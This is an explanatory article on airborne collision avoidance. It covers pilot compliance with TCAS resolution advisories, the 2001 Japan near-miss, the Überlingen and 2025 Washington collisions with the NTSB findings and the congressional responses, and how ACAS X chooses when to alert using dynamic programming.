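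In the United States, Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters for MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their data came from radars around large airports between 2008 and 2016. They counted a response if the aircraft reached only 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, because their radar data were too coarse to measure reaction time or acceleration. They included only first RAs to climb or descend, so the fair comparison is with the same RAs in Europe:

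| Source | What counts as a response | Share of crews |
|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, fixed-speed test | Required vertical speed at 8 seconds | 24% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, progress test | Expected change in vertical speed at 8 seconds | 31% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, adding weak and excessive responses | Any clear change in the right direction at 8 seconds | 73% |
| Londner and Moss | 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |
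| Londner and Moss, without parallel approaches | Same | 62% |

Changing the definition alone moves the European figure from 24 to 73 per cent. The American figure falls within that range, so the two studies don't show that pilots on one continent follow RAs more often. The rules also differed. FAA guidance at the time allowed crews to disregard an RA if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could stay safely clear, an exception that ICAO's rules don't contain.

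Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another, to find out when pilots respond to RAs. The strongest influences were whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach and whether the RA told the crew to reverse their current climb or descent. Away from parallel approaches, crews responded to 47 per cent of RAs that required a reversal and, from the same figures, to about 68 per cent of the others. On parallel approaches, they responded to only 7 per cent of RAs that required a reversal. Nearly all of these told a descending crew to climb, which would usually mean abandoning the landing because of an aircraft that the pilots could often see.

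Earlier work by Pritchett and Fleming on climb RAs, which Londner and Moss cite, also suggests that pilots comply more readily when an RA matches what the aircraft is already doing. The European data support this only in part. Crews followed "Climb" more often when they were already climbing than when they were descending (40 per cent against 25), but they followed "Descend" slightly less often when they were already descending than when they were climbing (37 per cent against 43).

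Ignoring an RA is not always dangerous. In an earlier analysis of US radar data, 51 per cent of RAs came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude. To estimate how pilots' responses affect collision risk, Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters that were more dangerous than these, using different assumptions about pilots. The estimated risk rose when they replaced a single average response rate with one that depended on the circumstances, because pilots were on average less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most. A safety study that assumes every crew is equally likely to comply will therefore overstate the protection TCAS provides.

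### The reasons pilots give

When crews do not follow an RA and have no valid reason, the most common cause is that they can see the other aircraft. This accounted for more than 70 per cent of such cases in the pilot survey. EUROCONTROL also lists trusting one's own judgement of the traffic, misreading the display, mishearing the instruction and giving priority to a controller. Whether a traffic advisory came first made little difference. Pilots recalled one before 80 per cent of the RAs they followed and 76 per cent of those they did not.

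One of EUROCONTROL's cases shows why a crew that can see the traffic should still follow the RA. A British Aerospace 125 business jet was approaching an airport outside controlled airspace when a small Cessna turned onto a head-on course at the same altitude. Both aircraft began to descend. At 1,700 feet the jet's crew heard "Climb, climb" but kept descending, because they had seen the Cessna and hadn't realised that it was descending too. Thirteen seconds later TCAS reversed the RA to "Descend, descend NOW". The aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. EUROCONTROL calculates that they would have had more than 250 feet of vertical separation if the crew had followed the first RA.

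In another case, a Boeing 777 was descending to 4,000 feet when a Cessna Citation climbed through 3,000 feet, where it should have levelled off. The 777's crew heard "Descend, crossing descend". The captain saw on the display that the Citation was below them and thought descending would bring the two aircraft closer. The controller, who had noticed the conflict, asked whether they could climb back to 5,000 feet. The crew levelled off at 4,000 feet instead of following the alert, and did not respond to the next one, "Increase descent". They began to follow a final "Climb, climb NOW", but the Citation had already passed them, half a nautical mile away horizontally and 100 to 200 feet vertically.

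A crossing RA can look wrong from the cockpit, as it did to this captain, but a crew that stops halfway can lose most of the benefit.

These cases are rare, but they make up a larger share of the most serious incidents. EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route, seven of them in the most severe category. In two of those seven, a crew did not fly as the RA required.

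### Japan, 31 January 2001

Shortly before 4 p.m., Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 of the same airline, was level at 37,000 feet on a crossing course. The two aircraft carried 677 people. A trainee controller was handling both under supervision, and an alert on his radar screen warned him of the conflict.

According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, the trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but used the 747's flight number. The 747's crew acknowledged and began to descend from about 37,000 feet. About eight seconds after the mistaken instruction, TCAS told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend.

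The DC-10's crew followed their RA, but the 747's captain kept descending, so both aircraft were now going down. He had already started the manoeuvre, could see the other aircraft, and was concerned about climbing at that altitude with the engines throttled back.

The trainee saw that the DC-10 was still a threat and told its crew to turn right, but they did not respond. His supervisor then took over and called a flight number that did not exist. Neither controller knew about the RAs.

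About 35 seconds after the RAs began, the pilots avoided a collision by eye. The 747's captain pushed the nose down sharply and passed beneath the DC-10, with roughly 135 metres between the aircraft. The manoeuvre injured about 100 people aboard the 747, some seriously.

The controller's slip created the conflict between the two commands, but TCAS had still given the two crews instructions that worked together. The 747's crew followed the controller's command instead, which made the DC-10 crew's correct response dangerous. The commission recommended that ICAO state clearly that pilots should follow an RA when it contradicts a controller. It published its report in July 2002, days after a second pair of crews had faced the same choice.

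### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, many of them schoolchildren. A Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two was flying for DHL from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that would cross near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, in airspace that the Swiss company Skyguide controlled from Zurich.

One controller was working two radar positions while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but could not get through. He was also busy with a delayed flight into Friedrichshafen and noticed the conflict late.

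The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, established this sequence, given here in local time:

| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 23:34:49 | Controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry | |
| 23:34:56 | "Climb, climb" | "Descend, descend" |
| 23:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 23:35:10 | | "Increase descent" |
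| 23:35:19 | | Crew report a TCAS descent |
| 23:35:24 | "Increase climb" | |
| 23:35:32 | Collision at about 34,900 feet | Collision |

Seven seconds before the RA, the controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they were starting to do so when it came. A co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, which seemed to settle the matter. He also told them to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left.

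The Boeing's crew obeyed their RA. They reported it 23 seconds after it began, but by then the controller had turned to his other traffic, believing the Tupolev's descent had solved the problem. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their RA. It also found that international and national regulations, airline manuals and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and in places contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described keeping a lookout and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. A crew trained on that text could reasonably think that a controller's instructions took priority over an RA.

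### Why the RA takes priority

ICAO revised its procedures for pilots in November 2003 to settle the question. A crew must follow a resolution advisory (RA) at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the RA. This applies in all airspace and all weather, even if the crew can see the traffic.

Following either the controller or TCAS could work if both crews followed the same one. Over Überlingen, the Tupolev's descent would have solved the problem if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so the rule has to name one source that every crew will follow. TCAS is the better choice because the two aircraft's systems coordinate opposite directions and check the result every second. A controller works from radar that updates more slowly, speaks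 to one crew at a time and normally doesn't know which direction TCAS has selected.

Even with the rule, a controller may unknowingly contradict the RA until the crew report it. The pilots then have to reject an instruction from someone they normally obey, during the busiest seconds of the encounter.

TCAS also needed to respond better when a crew makes the wrong choice. Version 7.0 failed to reverse the RA in a vertical chase if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. Version 7.1 fixed this by reversing the RA of the crew that is complying. According to EUROCONTROL, this kind of reversal requires at least ten seconds since the first RA and at least four seconds before the closest point of approach.

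Over Überlingen, those limits would have left 22 seconds, from 23:35:06 to 23:35:28, in which version 7.1 could have told the Boeing's crew to climb. We can't tell from the limits alone when the reversal would have come or whether the crew would have had time to complete it. The simulations described earlier suggest that when one pilot ignores an RA, version 7.1's new logic prevents many more near-collisions than it causes.

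The pilot survey suggests that controllers are no longer a leading reason for non-compliance. In the survey, seeing the traffic accounts for more than 70 per cent of the unjustified cases, so all other reasons together account for less than 30. No comparable survey from before 2003 shows how much of this change is due to the rule.

### Has "Level off" worked?

Under version 7.0, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" made up as many as two-thirds of all RAs. The phrase gave neither the direction of the change nor the limit, which could be 0, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute. Some pilots increased their vertical speed by mistake. Others reduced it as instructed but still flew through their cleared altitude, which could trigger another RA for an aircraft above or below. "Level off, level off" is an explicit instruction that always means a vertical speed of zero.

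The new phrase was meant to stop pilots from increasing their vertical speed when TCAS called for a reduction, and the best evidence that it worked is that the progress test found only one opposite response among 759 "Level off" RAs. The comparison with the old phrase is less certain because nobody applied the progress test to version 7.0. In the European data from 2011, before all airliners there had to carry version 7.1, the rate of opposite reactions across all types of RA was 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the later study.

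The old phrase "Adjust vertical speed" did better in the survey than its reputation suggests. It accounted for 18 per cent of the RAs that pilots said they had followed and about 20 per cent of those they said they had not. But a pilot who misunderstood the phrase might not have known it, so a survey is a poor way to detect this mistake.

Some crews still don't respond promptly to the new wording. On the progress test, 28 per cent of crews responded weakly to "Level off". Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often wait until the next standard flight level before levelling off, although TCAS requires them to do it at once. A pilot who waits has understood the instruction but treats it like an ordinary clearance.

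### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

In 2009, Airbus introduced on the A380 an autopilot that can fly an RA, and later offered it on other types. If the autopilot is on when the RA comes, it stays on and flies to the required vertical speed while the pilots monitor it. If a pilot is flying by hand, the flight director, a set of guidance bars on the main display, shows how far to raise or lower the nose.

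The system could help most with weak, late and excessive responses, which come from how the pilot flies the manoeuvre. It also means the crew doesn't have to act when the autopilot is on, so the aircraft would respond correctly even if they were startled or distracted. By the earlier formula for a level aircraft, starting the manoeuvre after one second instead of five would add about 100 feet of vertical separation.

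It would help less with a crew that has decided not to comply. A pilot who can see the other aircraft, or who trusts the controller more, can disconnect the autopilot. Of the 159 pilots in the survey who described an RA they had not followed, 94 said that automation had been flying the aircraft until then, which gives a rough limit on how many of these cases it could have helped with. In the other 65, a pilot was flying by hand for at least part of the time. Guidance bars might have helped in those cases, but the pilot would still have had to follow them.

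EUROCONTROL considered this function the only measure available to the crew that could limit the harm once a failure to follow an RA was under way. It reached that view by working through possible failures on paper, not by comparing aircraft with and without the function. The radar study doesn't provide that comparison either, because its data don't identify which Airbus aircraft had the automatic function. On the progress test, crews of the Airbus A320 family followed 61 per cent of their RAs, crews of the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900 followed 54 per cent, and crews of Embraer regional jets followed 72 per cent.

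A related Airbus function acts before any RA. If a traffic advisory sounds as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, the autopilot reduces the rate of climb or descent. This is meant to prevent the fast level-offs that cause many unneeded RAs, and it lets the aircraft respond to the first alert without the pilots having to guess what the other crew will do. The aircraft still goes to the altitude the controller assigned.

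## What happened over Washington when the second alert was switched off?

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory (TA) about 20 seconds before the collision. No resolution advisory (RA) followed, because the collision avoidance system (TCAS) suppresses every RA close to the ground. The pilots saw the helicopter and pulled up about one second before impact.

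TCAS worked as designed, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation by the investigator who led the NTSB's work on the jet's systems.

### The last two minutes

The jet, a CRJ700 operated by PSA Airlines, was approaching from the south at night with 64 people aboard. The tower controller had asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant turning right and then back left over the Potomac River. The helicopter, a Black Hawk with a crew of three, was flying south along the river on a route that ran close to the runway 33 approach. One controller was handling both aircraft on separate radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear what the other said to him.

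The controller was relying on visual separation, in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes over the job of staying clear of it. The NTSB gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller points out the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away, to the helicopter crew. The instructor pilot says he has it in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. |
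| 30 | The jet, turning left towards runway 33, descends through 500 feet. |
| 26 | A conflict alert appears and sounds on the controller's radar display. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight. At about the same moment the jet's crew, at 448 feet, hear "Traffic, traffic". |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. One of them presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind". |
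| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. The two aircraft are 0.84 nautical miles apart. |
| 6 | The instructor asks the pilot flying to move left. The jet rolls level on its final approach. |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull the nose up sharply. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide about 278 feet above sea level. |

The NTSB concluded that the instructor had reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying the jet. The jet was one of five airplanes approaching from the south. Because of poor radio reception, the crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have indicated that this one was heading for a different runway.

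### Was the TA on time?

When the TA sounded, the aircraft were about one nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. That gives a tau of 18 seconds, just inside the 20-second TA threshold for this height. The height difference was less than 200 feet, well within the 850-foot limit.

TCAS uses modified tau, so at this speed it can issue a TA once the aircraft are within 1.19 nautical miles of each other, about 21 seconds before they meet. The distance and speed are rounded, so they can't show whether the TA was a second early or late, but they are consistent with a TA that came on time.

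If the traffic advisory had come about six seconds later, the crew would not have heard it. The jet would have been below 400 feet, where the advisory appears only as the word "TRAFFIC" in yellow on the display.

### Why no RA could follow

TCAS had stopped issuing RAs when the jet descended through 900 feet, roughly a minute before the collision. From then on, the TA was the most urgent alert the crew could get, however close the helicopter came.

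The inhibit dates from a time when TCAS could not reliably distinguish aircraft in the air from aircraft on the ground. Aircraft waiting to take off triggered RAs in aircraft coming in to land, and a crew that obeyed one might have abandoned its landing because of a stationary aircraft. Wagner describes the inhibit heights as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

Mode S transponders can now transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground or airborne. The NTSB points out that this information could be used to filter out much of that nuisance traffic without suppressing every RA. But nobody has adjusted the inhibit heights accordingly, and ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II for airliners, uses the same ones.

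Pilots may not have had the limit in mind either. PSA's manual gave the 900-foot figure, but when investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the inhibits, only one knew the height at which RAs stop. The display shows "TA ONLY" in this state, but a pilot who misses that text could take the absence of an RA to mean that the traffic is no longer a threat, when in fact TCAS cannot issue one.

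### What the crew could learn from the TA

The spoken alert gave no direction, distance or height. The pilots had to look down at a display to see where the traffic was, then search for it outside. The captain's display covered a radius of 10 nautical miles and the first officer's covered 5, so a helicopter one mile away would have appeared close to the symbol for their own aircraft. TCAS symbols also don't show which way the traffic is moving.

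The display may not have shown a symbol for the helicopter. If only the antenna under the fuselage receives another aircraft's replies, TCAS gives that aircraft's range and height as text, without a bearing. The flight recorder doesn't register whether a TA included a bearing, so the NTSB could not tell whether this crew's did. PSA taught pilots about "no bearing" alerts in the classroom, but its simulator could not produce one.

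Neither pilot acknowledged the TA aloud or talked about looking for the traffic. They may have checked the display or searched the sky without speaking, which a voice recorder wouldn't capture. But the NTSB thought it unlikely that they could have made a focused visual search at that point in the approach.

To see how much work the approach involved, investigators had two PSA crews fly it in a simulator. The pilots rated their workload from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (task abandoned). They rated an ordinary approach to runway 1 at 1 or 2. When they circled to runway 33 with a TA at about the same place as in the accident, one crew gave 5 and 4, while both pilots in the other crew gave 7, meaning the workload was not tolerable. The second captain found that the aircraft had drifted too high while he looked for traffic, so he decided to abandon the landing.

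The TA accounted for only part of this load. In the second crew, the first officer rated the approach at 7 even without a TA, and the captain rated it at 5. The investigators had told the crews to search for five seconds when the TA came, and at least one captain looked to the right because he knew how the accident had happened. But the simulator left out that night's gusty wind. Two crews can't establish how the accident pilots divided their attention, but they show that searching for traffic competed with landing.

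Even a perfect response to the TA would have left the crew little time. Crews must not manoeuvre on a TA alone, so the pilots first had to find the helicopter. FAA guidance estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft as a threat, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. The TA came 20 seconds before the collision, so the crew had about seven and a half seconds to find a dark helicopter that barely moved across their view against the city lights.

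### The controller's alert

The tower's own warning system alerted the controller six seconds before TCAS alerted the jet's crew. The tower's system uses three separate methods to detect a conflict, but the alert looks and sounds the same whichever one triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

Controllers at the airport told investigators that these alerts were common and often concerned aircraft already moving apart. Radar replays show five separate alerts in the 18 minutes before the collision. The last one stopped seven seconds before impact and resumed only as the aircraft collided.

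The controller was busy with other traffic. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress as the board's chair, Homendy says that he had 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision, and that he and the pilots made 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. She also cites a 2021 study in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. The Washington controller questioned the helicopter crew about six seconds after the alert began. By his own recollection, he noticed the conflict during his normal scan, so the alert may not have prompted him.

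However, he first asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. FAA rules call for a safety alert when a controller recognises that aircraft are dangerously close. The prescribed wording gives the position of the traffic and, if feasible, a manoeuvre to make "immediately". Neither crew received such an alert. The question also let the helicopter crew repeat their earlier mistake, because an instructor watching the wrong aircraft could sincerely answer yes.

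### Would an earlier first alert have helped?

The NTSB used recorded position data to work out what information other equipment could have given the pilots. Much of this equipment relies on Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its GPS position about once a second, and one with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts and display the traffic. Wrong transponder settings kept the helicopter from making these broadcasts, but ground stations could have relayed its radar position to a jet with ADS-B In.

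In the table, the last column subtracts the FAA's 12.5 seconds to give the time left for finding the other aircraft.

| Alert | Crew | Seconds before impact | Seconds left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS TA, as received | Jet | 20 | 7.5 |
| ACAS Xa TA, simulated | Jet | 28 | 15.5 |
| First ADS-B In alert, simulated | Jet | 59 | 46.5 |
| Second ADS-B In alert, simulated | Jet | 35 | 22.5 |
| Tablet alert, simulated | Helicopter | 48 | 35.5 |

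With the first ADS-B In alert, the jet's crew would also have known where to look: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." The NTSB cites field trials by John Andrews in which traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective. These trials support a first alert more strongly than the NASA simulator study did, although pilots who spot an aircraft must still avoid it.

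More time would not have guaranteed that the crew saw the helicopter. It was harder to see at three miles than at one, and the pilots would have had to keep searching while flying a demanding approach. ADS-B In also issues no RAs, and the FAA says the system's traffic display is not intended for collision avoidance unless certified for that purpose. An early alert would therefore still have left the crew to find the helicopter by eye.

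An alert can be early and specific and still not reach anyone. The helicopter crew carried tablets with an app that could have announced the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch the screens on these low routes because the flying was too demanding. The app also stops giving spoken alerts below 250 feet, and the helicopter was only 9 feet above that limit when the alert would have come.

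### What if TCAS had still been able to issue an RA?

The existing formulas give a rough estimate of when an RA could have come if TCAS had kept using its lowest RA settings, a threshold of 15 seconds and a DMOD of 0.20 nautical miles, all the way to the ground. At 200 knots, an RA would have been possible at about 0.88 nautical miles, nearly 16 seconds before impact and about four seconds after the TA.

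If the RA had been "Climb" and the crew had responded as TCAS assumes, the jet would have been almost 290 feet above its actual path at the time of the collision. A crew that took 10 seconds to respond instead of 5 would still have gained about 120 feet. So an RA could have prevented the collision even though it would have left much less time than the TA, because the crew would not have needed to find the helicopter first.

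This calculation assumes perfect tracking. For a better test, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB at least 100 times with each combination of equipment, varying the errors in the surveillance data. Its model did not include the size of the aircraft, so the laboratory counted near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In general, the risk of an actual collision is about a tenth of the risk of a near one. The simulated pilots never manoeuvred in response to a TA. They obeyed every RA, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

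| Change | Reduction in risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with RAs down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet unchanged | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa, with its present inhibits, could not have issued a resolution advisory over Washington. It would have given the jet's crew an earlier traffic advisory, but the large reduction in the table depends on the lower limit.

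ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, helped even with the jet's inhibit unchanged, because it gave instructions to the helicopter crew. However, its draft design stops alerting below 200 feet, which was also the ceiling of the helicopter route at this point. The accident crew were above that ceiling, partly because the Army had not made sure that pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. A crew that kept to the ceiling could have flown this stretch without any alerts from ACAS Xr. The laboratory found that lowering the cutoff to 100 feet would make the system significantly safer.

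The main weakness in these results is that they depend on pilots always obeying an RA. US crews on parallel approaches, who could often see the other aircraft, rarely followed an RA to climb away from a landing. The accident crew could not see the other aircraft, so they might have been more willing to obey, but no simulation can settle that.

The laboratory also replayed only one accident. Its figures show what lower inhibits could have done in that encounter, but not how many unneeded RAs they would cause during ordinary landings. Anyone deciding whether to lower the inhibits has to weigh those unneeded RAs too.

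### What the NTSB blamed, and what it asked for

The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft as one of several contributing factors, and did not treat the missing RA as a cause of the accident. Among the causes, it put the FAA first, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review the route and not acting on warnings about collision risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, the overloaded tower team and the Army's handling of altimeter errors.

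This order makes sense for a system that the FAA calls a last resort. A better alert might have saved the two crews that night, but other helicopters on the route would still have flown close to landing aircraft.

Several of the NTSB's 50 recommendations would change how the two stages work. The NTSB asked the FAA to make the spoken TA include the traffic's clock position, relative height, distance and whether it is climbing or descending, and to require display symbols that show the traffic's direction of travel. The longer message would take more time to speak, but the pilot would not have to look down at the display before looking outside.

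The NTSB was more cautious about the second stage. It asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue TAs and RAs at lower heights, and to require the change only if the study supported it. It also wanted controllers to get conflict alerts that better reflect how severe each conflict is, and then training in how to use them.

### How the FAA and Congress have responded

The FAA began in March 2025 by removing the section of the helicopter route nearest the airport from its charts and stopping the use of runway 33 during the few helicopter flights it still allowed nearby. It has since barred controllers from relying solely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, according to KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026). These measures address the causes that the NTSB ranked highest, and they don't depend on anyone noticing an alert.

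Congress has mostly argued about ADS-B In, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have required ADS-B In on commercial and military flights in busy airspace, but it fell one vote short in the House after the Pentagon withdrew its support, as CBS News reported in *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

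The House then passed a bill of its own, the ALERT Act. The NTSB had analysed an earlier version of that bill and found that it fell short on most of the recommendations about alerts:

| Recommendation | What the earlier ALERT Act would have done |
|---|---|
| Spoken TA that says where to look | Changed the performance standards, but not required the new alerts on existing TCAS units |
| Lower inhibits in ACAS Xa, if safe | Required a study, but left any change to a rulemaking process |
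| Controller alerts that reflect severity | Set up a task force and required a plan |
| ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is required | Covered fewer aircraft in parts of that airspace, and required only equipment "capable" of receiving the signals |
| ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the busiest airspace | Covered civil helicopters only |

The NTSB objected to requiring only a study of an improvement rather than the improvement itself. But its own recommendation on the inhibits also began with a study, so there it objected mainly that a favourable result would not automatically lead to a requirement.

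On 17 November 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced that the two chambers had agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. Cruz said he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. The next day, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that negotiators had still not settled the provisions for military aircraft, such as the helicopter in this collision.

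## How do newer systems set the stages?

Every second, ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS II, compares the expected penalty for each possible resolution advisory (RA) with the expected penalty for staying silent, and picks the option with the lowest. A collision carries a large penalty and an RA a small one, so ACAS X issues an RA once the risk of waiting outweighs the disruption of an alert, not at a fixed time. The published optimisation covers RAs, and its designers say much less about how the system times the traffic advisory (TA). In simulations ACAS X is safer than TCAS II and alerts less often, but in January 2026 the NTSB reported that no operational airliner version had entered service.

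### Why engineers started again

TCAS II runs on a large collection of hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2025 review by Katz, Moss and colleagues from Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, explains that a small change to one rule can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict. Each change therefore needs extensive analysis.

Most RAs also came during normal flying. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) breaks down the RAs from more than four years of US monitoring. Half involved aircraft safely 500 feet apart, 15 per cent came in airport traffic patterns, 12 per cent on approaches to parallel runways, and 6 per cent when controllers had kept the aircraft 1,000 feet apart.

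Lincoln Laboratory began work on a different, optimised logic in 2008. The FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012) compares it with three alternatives: modifying the TCAS rules, planning a path from a single predicted trajectory, and alerting when the probability of a collision passes a set value. The FAA judged the optimised logic the most adaptable. Alerting at a set probability would not have accounted for the information the system might gain by waiting another second.

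### The model and the costs

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. They must specify the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a penalty for each outcome.

For vertical RAs, a state consists of five numbers: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the RA already in force (if any), and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. That time resembles tau, but it is now one of several inputs. Representing all the horizontal motion with one number keeps the problem small enough to solve.

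The actions are the RAs and "no alert". *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists 16 possible RAs.

The probabilities describe what might happen over the next second. According to Katz and colleagues, the other aircraft's accelerations in the model are random and average zero, and the pilot has the same chance of starting to respond in each second. If that chance were 20 per cent, the average delay would be five seconds, as assumed in TCAS, but about 11 per cent of pilots would still not have started to respond after ten. Allowing for those pilots may lead the optimiser to alert earlier or choose a different RA.

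Engineers assign a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA. The ratio between these penalties determines how many unneeded RAs the designers will accept to prevent one collision. TCAS makes the same trade-off through dozens of thresholds and exceptions.

### Working backwards from the collision

A computer then finds the best action in every state, in a calculation called dynamic programming. It uses this recursion:

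Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

V(s′) = the lowest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state one second later will be s′, and the sum runs over every possible s′. V(s′) is the expected cost from then on if the system always takes the best action. Q(s, a) is therefore the total expected cost of choosing a now.

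The computer starts at the moment of closest approach, where V equals the collision penalty if the aircraft have collided and zero if they have not. From those values it calculates Q for every state one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on. It stores the results in a table, which manufacturers load into the onboard equipment.

In 2012 the problem had as many as ten million states. A desktop computer solved it in about ten minutes and produced a table of roughly 300 megabytes. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) confirms that engineers generated the logic for every version of ACAS X this way.

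### Alert now, or wait one more second?

The following numbers are invented. An airliner is flying level while another aircraft climbs towards it and may level off below. A collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an RA carries a penalty of 20. If the other aircraft levels off before an RA, the penalty is zero.

| Moment | Chance of collision after an RA now | Cost of an RA now | Chance the other aircraft is still climbing a second later | Cost of waiting | Best action |
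|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second 0 | 0.05% | 20 + 5 = 25 | 40% | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | Wait |
| Second 1 | 0.2% | 20 + 20 = 40 | 90% | 0.9 × 120 = 108 | RA |
| Second 2 | 1% | 20 + 100 = 120 | not needed | assumed above 120 | RA |

The computer fills in the table from the bottom. At second 2, the lowest available cost is 120. At second 1, waiting has a 90 per cent chance of leading to that cost, so its expected cost is 108, and an RA is better because its cost is only 40. At second 0, waiting has a 40 per cent chance of leading to that cost of 40, so its expected cost is 16, which is lower than the alternative's cost of 25.

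The chance of a continued climb rises from 40 to 90 per cent because most aircraft that are going to level off would have started by then. Waiting at second 0 raises the risk of a collision slightly, from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, but avoids an unneeded RA in 60 per cent of cases. If the penalty for an RA were less than 5 instead of 20, the system would alert at second 0. The timing of the alert therefore follows from the penalties and probabilities, and nobody sets it directly.

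Simplified plots by Kochenderfer and colleagues show the same behaviour. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same height and still some distance apart, the best action can be to wait until one has drifted above or below the other. An early RA might be unnecessary, or the system might later have to reverse it. TCAS does not wait in this way, and the result surprised many people who had worked on it for years.

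The plots also have a region just before the collision where the best action is not to alert. In the simplified model, every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an RA issued with less time than that can't help and only adds the penalty for alerting. The real model includes pilots who respond faster, so an RA remains useful closer to the collision.

### When the aircraft's state is uncertain

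The recursion assumes that the system knows the state exactly, but its sensors are imperfect. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and updates them every second. It averages the stored costs with those probabilities as weights:

Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) × Q(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability that the true state is s. The system chooses the action with the lowest average.

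Suppose that at second 1 in the example, the tracker gives a 70 per cent probability that the other aircraft is still climbing and 30 per cent that it has levelled off. If it has levelled off, the penalty is 20 for an RA and zero for waiting. The weighted penalty is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 for an RA and 0.7 × 108 = 75.6 for waiting. The system would therefore issue the RA, and would do so unless the probability of a climb fell below about 23 per cent.

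TCAS uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed, and a separate rule withholds the RA if the track is too uncertain. ACAS X can still alert on an uncertain track if the possible collision is bad enough.

The weighted average is a shortcut called QMDP. It accounts for uncertainty about the current state but assumes there will be none from the next second on. This can make waiting look more useful than it is, because a real tracker's estimate may be just as uncertain a second later.

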